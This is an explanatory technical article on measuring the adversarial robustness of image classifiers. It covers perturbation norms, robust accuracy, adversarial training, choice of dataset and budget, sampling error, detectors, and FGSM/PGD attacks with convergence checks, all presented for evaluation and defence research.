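# Measuring the adversarial vulnerability of image classifiers: benchmark tests and weight inspection

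## What is measured: small changes that make a classifier fail

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat", "truck" or "the digit 7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images. Altering an image's pixels in the right way, by amounts too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate network give the wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

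NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 papers on fooling spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks for image classification had the same problem, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues independently arrived at a similar method that year. Measurement matters so much in this field because researchers have since proposed many defences, and most failed under harder tests.

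### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full intensity). Image files typically store 256 levels for each value, so the smallest step on this scale is 1/255.

A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between the input and the final scores are called hidden layers. In networks built for images, many of them are convolutional, meaning they slide small arrays of weights, called filters, across the image. The last layer produces one score per category.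 A function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the network's label is the category with the largest number.

Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. The training algorithm repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

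An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and treat the image as the adjustable part. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) introduces attacks this way. The gradient with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. A positive number means that raising that colour value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it slightly would.

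### The size of a change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an altered image x′ that the classifier gets wrong and whose distance from the original x is at most some small ε, called the perturbation budget. The definition needs this limit because an attacker without one could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. A change within the budget is assumed to be too small to alter what the image shows. An attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

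Researchers use four norms to measure the distance between an original image and a changed one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) adds ℓ1. The table uses each norm to measure two changes to a 32-by-32 colour image. One change shifts every colour value by 8/255, and the other turns a single black pixel white.

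| Norm | What it measures | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One pixel from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels changed | 1,024 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one value | 0.031 | 1 |

The two changes have almost the same ℓ2 length, but one faintly alters the whole image and the other is a visible dot. The dot is about 32 times larger than the faint alteration under ℓ∞ and about 32 times smaller under ℓ1. A budget is therefore meaningful only if its norm is specified. Carlini and Wagner note that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

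### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier f,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

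The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum runs over every permitted change δ (the result must still be a valid image, with values between 0 and 1), so an image scores 0 if even one permitted change makes the label wrong. The formula averages these worst cases over the test set. When ε is zero, no change is permitted, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

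The quantity is hard to measure because it is a minimum. Random trials are a poor way to find a worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Exact calculation is rarely an option either. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) state in *RobustBench* that it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that nobody knows a generally fast method for it.

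So researchers run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 350 of those 900. Robust accuracy is at most 55%. It could be lower, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the remaining 550 images. Every robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

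An alternative is to measure the smallest change that causes an error on each test image, then report the mean or median over the images. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) accordingly divides attacks into fixed-budget attacks, which search for the most damaging change within ε, and minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error.

### Why small changes add up

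*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why imperceptible changes to an image can make a classifier fail, using only addition and multiplication.

Suppose a classifier with two categories computes a single score by multiplying each of an image's 3,072 colour values by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. To lower the score, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. In general, the worst-case change in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is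 0.0314 × 30.72.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change, keeping the size the same. Most of the effects cancel. The typical change in the score is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is some 55 times smaller. A cat image with a score of 0.5 would survive practically any random change of this size, while the attacker's change would take it to −0.46 and the label to "dog". (On a real image the attacker would achieve slightly less, since values already at 0 or 1 can move in one direction only.)

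The gap widens with more inputs, because the effect of an aligned change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of that number. This assumes that the average weight stays the same size as inputs are added, which may not be true in a trained model.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% after the worst-case change with ε = 0.25. That is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

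Deep networks are nonlinear, but those built from ReLUs are piecewise linear, so within small regions of the input space their scores behave just like the score above. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reasoned that shifting every input value by ε, with signs taken from the gradient, should damage networks too. On the same handwritten digits, again with ε = 0.25, this fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produced an error rate of 89.4% in a network with hidden layers.

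### Training against attacks

Standard training lowers the average loss on unaltered images, and nothing in that objective rewards resistance to an attacker. Adversarial training changes the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

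Here θ stands for the network's weights and biases, L for the loss, and 𝔼 for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization finds the change to each image that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the average loss low even under those changes. In practice, for each batch of training images, an attack such as PGD (projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps) searches for the changes that most increase the current network's loss. The training algorithm then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels.

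Mądry and colleagues applied this method to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten categories, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. With standard training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. NIST says the method usually reduces clean accuracy. Later work has improved on the 2017 network's clean and adversarial accuracy, but its training objective remains the standard starting point.

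The experiment also shows a limit of the linear explanation. FGSM, which takes one step, left 56.1% of the labels correct, about ten percentage points more than PGD, which takes twenty. If the network had been close to linear across the whole range of allowed changes, one step would have done nearly as much damage as twenty. Although linearity explains well why small changes can add up, a single step may not find the most damaging one.

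Training with random noise cannot replace the inner search. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of a fixed size added to each pixel, the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced this to 17.9%.

### What the attacker knows

All of these attacks use the gradient, and an attacker needs the network's weights to compute it directly. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack, though NIST defines the term more broadly as an attack with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model. The attacker can still send it images and learn from its answers, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. The attacker can also train a substitute network and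 build adversarial examples against that. These examples often work on the target too, because different networks tend to make mistakes on the same altered images.

Measured accuracy can change drastically with how much access the attacker has. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD in three ways. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, and to 64.2% when the images were built against a separately trained copy. When they were built against a copy that had received only standard training, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the clean accuracy, so that test alone would have made the network look almost immune.

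White-box access has become the usual setting for this reason. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Carlini and colleagues draw on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They argue that a defence that resists white-box attackers will also resist black-box attackers, but that the reverse does not follow. However, a failed white-box attack is only evidence that a defence is resistant, not proof.

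### Behaviour and weights

Researchers study the effect of adversarial training by attacking a network trained this way and counting its errors, or by comparing its weights with those of a network that had standard training.

For the linear cat-and-dog classifier, these are equivalent. Anyone with the weights can add up their absolute values, multiply by ε and get the exact worst case without running an attack. A deep network's weights determine all of its outputs, so in principle they also determine its robust accuracy. But Croce and colleagues describe the calculation needed to find it as NP-hard, and nobody can calculate it from the weights of a large network.

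Attacks measure how often a classifier fails for a given budget and kind of attacker. Comparing weights helps show what the training changed inside the network, and perhaps why the network now resists attack. Goodfellow and colleagues did a little of both in 2014. They found that adversarial training cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, and noticed that the trained network's weights had become "significantly more localized and interpretable". Nobody could have worked out the new error rate from those weights, and it doesn't show which of the weight changes mattered.

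## Choosing the dataset, the test images and the size of the change

Before running an attack, an evaluator has to choose a dataset, the number of test images to use, a norm and a budget. A poor choice can spoil the result, however carefully the attack is run.

### Four datasets and their usual budgets

Most published robust accuracies come from four collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Images | Categories | Test images | Usual budget |
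|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10,000 | ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects, animals and scenes, 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 10,000 | ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 50,000 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

The MNIST budget comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the others come from RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' public ranking of robust classifiers. ImageNet's budget is half of CIFAR's, but the attacker may change all 150,528 of an ImageNet network's input values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR network has.

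These budgets are conventions. Croce and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same. Some evidence suggests that 8/255 is a sensible size. On images of ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that changes of up to 8/255 were imperceptible and changes of at least 16/255 were noticeable. The CIFAR-10 budget was still 8/255 in the March 2026 snapshot of the RobustBench ranking that *Auto-ART* (2026) used. The MNIST budget is less settled. Some researchers use 0.1 instead of 0.3, and robust accuracies measured at these two budgets are not comparable.

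Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to justify the budget they choose, and say attackers must stay within it. If a defence's designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an ℓ∞ size below 0.1 may be informative, but it refutes the claim only if its ℓ2 size is also at most 1.5.

### Getting the pixel scale right

Some programs store pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues use both scales in one paper, giving the budget ε as 0.3 for MNIST and as 8 for CIFAR-10. Applying a budget on the wrong scale ruins the test. A budget of 8 on the 0 to 1 scale lets the attacker replace the image with any other, while a budget of 8/255 on the 0 to 255 scale allows changes of only about 0.03 of one brightness level, which rounding to whole levels erases.

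A less obvious error comes from normalisation. For many networks, the program first subtracts the dataset's average from each pixel value and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. For CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is about 0.25 in each colour. If an evaluator applies ε = 8/255 to the normalised values, the actual change to the image is only about 2/255. The evaluator will still report 8/255, and the network will look more robust than it is.

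A fourfold change in the budget can greatly change an attack's success rate. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test, on a CIFAR-10 network with no defence. AutoAttack succeeded on 94.4% of images at a budget of 2/255 and on 23.1% at 0.5/255. An evaluator who meant to use the larger budget but used the smaller one would miss most of the network's failures.

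Some networks normalise each image by its own average and spread, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks do. Applying the attack's budget to the normalised values then gives each image a different budget in pixel values, with the smallest going to low-contrast images. Normalised CIFAR-10 values also run from roughly −2 to 2, so an attack that clips them to between 0 and 1 erases all detail darker than average, and the network fails because of the clipping rather than the adversarial change. The usual remedy for both problems is to make normalisation the network's first layer, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values from 0 to 1.

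### Budgets that are too large and images that are too easy

On the 0 to 1 scale, no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from middle grey. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier must give that square a single label. If there are ten equally common categories, that label is correct for only a tenth of the images, so true robust accuracy at this budget cannot exceed 10%.

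Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The accuracy was that high because the paper's only attack, the single-step FGSM, was weak. The ballot experiments produced a similarly impossible result. One network's accuracy under attack was 0% at a budget of 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the true accuracy at 255/255 must also be 0%.

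MNIST has a different weakness, which is that its digits are nearly pure black and white. At ε = 0.3, an attack can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 or lower a white one to at least 0.7, so rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 restores both. If the images were purely black and white, a classifier that began with this step would have a robust accuracy equal to its clean accuracy for every ε below 0.5. Nothing comparable works on photographs, where most pixel values lie between the extremes and carry information. A high score on MNIST at ε = 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that a training method will do well on other datasets.

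### The same task with different pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that the problem is not limited to MNIST. Robust accuracy can change greatly when the pixel values change but the task stays the same.

They begin with a mathematical example, which is easy to follow with CIFAR-sized images. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 values is a random number between 0 and 1. One task labels an image by whether its first value is above 0.5, and another by whether the sum of all its values is above 1,536, the halfway point. An invertible rearrangement of the images turns one task into the other, and a perfect classifier exists for both. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can change the label in the first task only when the first value is within 0.031 of 0.5, as it is in 6.3% of images. In the second task, the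 sum typically differs from 1,536 by about 16, but the attacker can shift it by about 95, so practically every image is vulnerable.

For their experiments, Ding and colleagues made versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that people can still read. They blurred the MNIST digits to add grey values. In CIFAR-10 they pushed each value x away from middle grey:

$$\hat{x}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

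At p = 2 the image is unchanged. At p = 16 a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91, and at infinite p every value becomes 0 or 1. Ding and colleagues trained and tested new networks on each version, using PGD with the usual budgets.

| Version | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
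| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, reduced contrast (p = 1) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Changing from the original CIFAR-10 to the p = 16 version lowered clean accuracy under standard training by about two points and raised robust accuracy under adversarial training by 36 points. These robust accuracies are upper bounds because they were measured with PGD alone. The evidence for black-and-white MNIST is firmer because Ding and colleagues trained a network on it with a provable method. Its guaranteed robust error was 3.0%, compared with 37.7% for the same method on the original digits.

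Neither the limits on pixel values nor the distance between categories explained the difference in robustness. Pixel values at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting the attack go outside the valid range hardly changed the results. Stretching the contrast also moves the categories further apart, but when Ding and colleagues scaled the black-and-white digits to match the distances between categories in a blurred version, robust accuracy was still 98.6%, against 91.3% for the blurred digits.

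The effect also appears with ordinary differences between photographs. Brightening or darkening the CIFAR-10 images barely changed the clean accuracy of standard training but changed robust accuracy considerably. Images that are harder to classify can also give higher robust accuracy. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small grey pictures of clothing. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to their outlines, the clean accuracy of standard training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but the robust accuracy of adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the training method and on the images, including how they were photographed and processed.

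### How far apart the categories are

Robust accuracy might be low simply because the budget allows too large a change. If changes within the budget could turn a cat image and a dog image from the dataset into the same image, no classifier could get both right.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked for this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) by finding, for each image, the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these ℓ∞ distances. SVHN is a set of house numbers from street photographs, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-category version of ImageNet, used here at 64 by 64 pixels.

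| Dataset | Budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are more than twice the budget, so the two images in each pair would remain different even if both were changed by the full budget. This also holds for MNIST at the more common budget of 0.3, since 0.6 is less than 0.737. Yang and colleagues calculated these figures after excluding a handful of images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of SVHN's 73,257 training images.

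They also proved that when categories are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to every change up to r. This classifier assigns each image to the category with the nearest member. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own category and more than r from all the others.

However, the proof concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Training may also fail to find a good classifier even if one exists. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network with the test images included, which reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. With ordinary adversarial training, which does not use the test images, their network reached 42.1% under a strong attack. Overlapping categories therefore do not explain the low CIFAR-10 scores at 8/255. The more likely causes are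 the training methods and how poorly their robustness carries over to new images.

### How many test images

Attacks are slow, so evaluators often run them on only part of the test set. The cost is a larger sampling error. For a measured robust accuracy p on N randomly chosen images, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If p is 60%, the interval is about ±1 percentage point with 10,000 images, ±3 with 1,000, and ±7 with 200. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

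Published results show errors of the expected size. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports accuracies about two points lower on a subset of 200 CIFAR-10 images than on a subset of 500 or the full test set. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) evaluates a defence on 512 images because attacking it is slow. To check this subset, the paper also runs existing classifiers on it. One scored 31.1% on the subset, against 29.2% in RobustBench, and another scored 27.0%, against 26.2%. Neither gap is surprising, because the interval for 512 images and an accuracy near 30% is about ±4 points.

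*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) attacks 500 images and uses the results to estimate robust accuracy on 10,000. The method uses the gap between a network's highest and second-highest scores. It finds the gap that best separates the robust images from the vulnerable ones among the 500, then counts how many of the 10,000 the network classifies correctly with a larger gap. The estimates were accurate for the networks in that paper, but the method fails for any network in which a large gap does not correspond to a large distance to the nearest error.

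The interval accounts only for random variation in the choice of test images. If the attack misses adversarial examples, the whole interval is too high, and adding images narrows it without correcting the error.

### Comparing two classifiers

Testing two classifiers on the same images lets the evaluator compare them image by image. This comparison may detect a difference even when the intervals around their separate scores overlap, as they would if classifier A had a robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images and classifier B had 62%, each ±3 points.

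If classifiers A and B are tested on the same 1,000 images, both might withstand the attack on 580 and both fail on 360, while only A withstands it on 20 and only B on 40. B's accuracy under attack is then 2 percentage points higher, a difference that comes entirely from the 60 images on which they disagree. The 95% interval for the difference is 2 ± 1.5 points, which excludes zero. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each classifier, the interval would have been 2 ± 4.3. Using the same images helps less when the classifiers fail on different ones. If only A had withstood the attack on 140 images and only B on 160, the interval would have been 2 ± 3.4.

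Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, since an average can hide images on which a supposedly weaker attack succeeds and a stronger one fails.

Two networks trained by the same method, with different random starting weights and a different order of images, will have somewhat different robust accuracies. A larger test set measures each network more precisely but cannot show whether one is better because of its training method or by chance. To find out, the evaluator has to train several networks with each method and compare the averages. This takes a lot of computation with adversarial training, and Yang and colleagues, for example, report a single run of each experiment. Some papers average over random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), but the seeds do not always control training. *Auto-ART* uses five seeds, which affect the choice of data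 and the starting points of attacks, so its ranges leave out the variation between training runs.

### A percentage of what?

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Out of 10,000 images, it classified 8,730 correctly before the attack and 4,580 after it, so the attack turned 4,150 correct answers into wrong ones. The attack's success rate is 47.5% if the evaluator divides by the 8,730 images classified correctly before the attack, or 41.5% if they divide by all 10,000. It is 54.2% if they count every wrong answer, including those the network gave without any attack.

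Attack success rates can rank classifiers in the wrong order. A network with 60% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy would have a success rate of 33.3% among the images it first classified correctly. This looks better than the other network's 47.5%, even though this network classifies fewer images correctly both with and without an attack.

Papers differ in what they count as a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues note that many require the network to have labelled the original image correctly, while some count any change of label, even if the first label was wrong. On the version of CIFAR-10 in which every value is 0 or 1, Ding and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 79.7%. The same network scored 99.2% when they measured only whether its original answer, right or wrong, stayed the same under attack. Reporting both clean accuracy and robust accuracy as shares of all test images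 avoids this confusion and lets readers calculate the attack's success rate on correctly labelled images.

### Is 8/255 too easy to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues object to the standard CIFAR-10 test because they consider changes of 8/255 unrealistically large. A simple program can detect these changes, though a person may not notice them. Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns, and then uses a standard statistical classifier to tell altered images from unaltered ones.

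AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled their undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, but the detector caught all the altered images. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that works, also fooled the network every time, and the detector missed 53% of the DeepFool images and 43% of the Carlini–Wagner images. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gives credit for protection against attacks that would rarely succeed in practice, and may hold back more useful defences.

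These figures leave out the detector's false alarms. Its reported score, which combines missed attacks with false alarms, implies that it rejected about 8% of unaltered images, assuming the test had equal numbers of altered and unaltered images.

A more serious problem is that nobody attacked the detector. AutoAttack was run against the classifier alone, with no information about the second program checking the images. Carlini and colleagues call protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector "an absolute bare-minimum". Because the detector is part of the defence, a proper test would search for images that both fool the classifier and get past the detector.

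Theory also gives reason to doubt that detection is easier than robust classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust at a budget of ε could build a classifier robust at ε/2. The classifier uses the label of any image that the detector accepts. If the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, and a robust detector accepts no misclassified image within ε.

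The search would be far too slow to use in practice. Tramèr argues that the result still matters, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore be as remarkable as a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier at the time, without extra data, had about 79% at 4/255. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later attacks broke many of them completely.

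Lorenz and colleagues are right that a change of 8/255 is much larger than an attacker needs against an undefended network, but a benchmark for adversarially trained networks needs a change large enough to show differences between them. They also found that, on ImageNet pictures, the share of AutoAttack images that fooled the network and escaped the detector fell as resolution rose, from 11% at 32 by 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 by 64 and 0.7% at 128 by 128.

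Resolution also affects the attack. Lorenz and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces and attacked them with an ε of only 1/255. The attack succeeded on 27.7% of images at the lowest resolution, 69.9% at the middle one and 98.0% at the highest. This fits the fact that small changes to many inputs add up, so an image with more pixels gives the attacker more changes to combine. These networks had no defence, and adversarially trained ones might respond differently, but these results show that the same ε need not be an equally severe test on small and large images.

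## Running gradient attacks and checking that they have converged

Once the images, norm and budget are fixed, the evaluator has to search for adversarial examples, usually with FGSM or PGD, and then check whether a more extensive search would find more.

### FGSM: one full-sized step

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts every pixel value by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient:

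$$x'=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))\big)$$

The sign function returns +1, −1 or 0. Clipping sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, so the result is a valid image. The step finds the worst case for the linear cat-and-dog classifier, but in a deep network the gradient can change direction partway through the step.

### PGD: many small steps

PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

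$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y))\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the region within ε of the original. Under ℓ∞, the projection clips the change in each value to at most ε in either direction. Under ℓ2, the attack usually steps along the gradient itself, and the projection scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer.

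Suppose an image has two grey pixels, p = 0.50 and q = 0.05, and the attack has a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.08. The loss is L = p + 10q(p − 0.55), and the classifier mislabels the image whenever L exceeds 0.62. The gradient of L is 1 + 10q with respect to p and 10(p − 0.55) with respect to q.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current values (p, q) | (0.50, 0.05) | (0.58, 0.00) |
| Gradient | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.0, 0.3) |
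| After a move of 0.08 | (0.58, −0.03) | (0.66, 0.08) |
| After projection | (0.58, −0.03) | (0.60, 0.08) |
| After clipping | (0.58, 0.00) | (0.60, 0.08) |
| Loss | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Two steps of PGD produce an adversarial example. FGSM uses only the first gradient, so it moves to (0.60, −0.05), clips to (0.60, 0.00) and stops at a loss of 0.60, where the label is still correct. FGSM lowers q when it should raise it, because the gradient for q changes sign once p passes 0.55. A third PGD step would take q to its limit of 0.15 and the loss to 0.675, the highest value within the budget. Further steps would change nothing, so the attack would have converged.

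### Choosing the settings

The right step size depends on the number of steps. If the steps are very small, the attack may end before it reaches a damaging point, and if they are very large, it may jump over that point. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2/255 and used twenty steps for their hardest test. Seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 14/255, but the allowed range is 16/255 wide, so a value that starts at one edge cannot reach the other. Some attacks start with large steps and shrink them, and Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs.

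PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, because different starting points can lead to different results. The evaluator can run it several times per image and count the image as robust only if every run fails. Suppose three runs each fool the classifier on 40 of 100 images, but not the same 40, and together they fool it on 55. Accuracy under attack is then 45%, although each run alone would give 60%. The same rule applies when the evaluator combines different attacks.

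An untargeted attack adds each gradient step to raise the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack subtracts it to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label. With ten categories, an evaluator can target each of the nine wrong labels in turn. On MNIST, a 40-step targeted attack by Mądry and colleagues left 92.7% of predictions correct, compared with 93.2% for the untargeted version.

The program must also check the label after every step and keep any adversarial example it finds, because an attack can succeed at step 12 and then move on to an image that the network classifies correctly. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded.

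### Has the attack levelled off?

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. They also advise plotting success against the number of steps and trying other step sizes. A plot of the average loss helps, but it can look flat while a few images are still about to change label. Robust accuracy should therefore have its own plots, one against steps and one against restarts.

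Pintor and colleagues measure convergence separately for each image. Their program records the best loss found so far at every step, then calculates what share of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the share is 1% or more, the attack has not converged. For example, if the best loss rose from 0.2 to 2.2 over 100 steps, a gain of 0.02 or more in the last ten would mean the attack needs more steps or larger ones. They warn that an attack can pass all their checks and still be weaker than another attack.

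A flat loss curve shows that the attack has stopped improving at one budget, but gives little evidence about other budgets. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained one Fashion-MNIST network against changes of size ε = 0.1 and another against changes of size ε = 0.2. The test used 20 PGD steps of size ε/4, with three random starts per image, and the loss levelled off before the last step. At ε = 0.1, the two networks had similar average final losses (0.388 and 0.440) and similar robust accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%). At ε = 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness, but this conclusion compares losses at ε = 0.1 with accuracies at ε = 0.2.

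Stopping an attack too early can be far more misleading. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks, each with a newly trained final layer, on 994 images from 100 ImageNet categories. The ℓ2 budget was 0.25. They counted an image as surviving if the correct category still outscored the category that had been its closest rival before the attack. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived ten steps of PGD, but only 8.4% survived 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the survival rate fell by only 2.0 percentage points between ten and 200 steps.

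Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points, and the ten-step survival rates did not indicate which ones. Their rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A much better indicator was the extra reduction in the correct category's lead from taking ten steps instead of one, relative to the reduction that the gradient predicted, which had a rank correlation of 0.811. This measure is useful because long attacks take much more computation. The 200-step test took 41 GPU-hours and the ten-step test about two.

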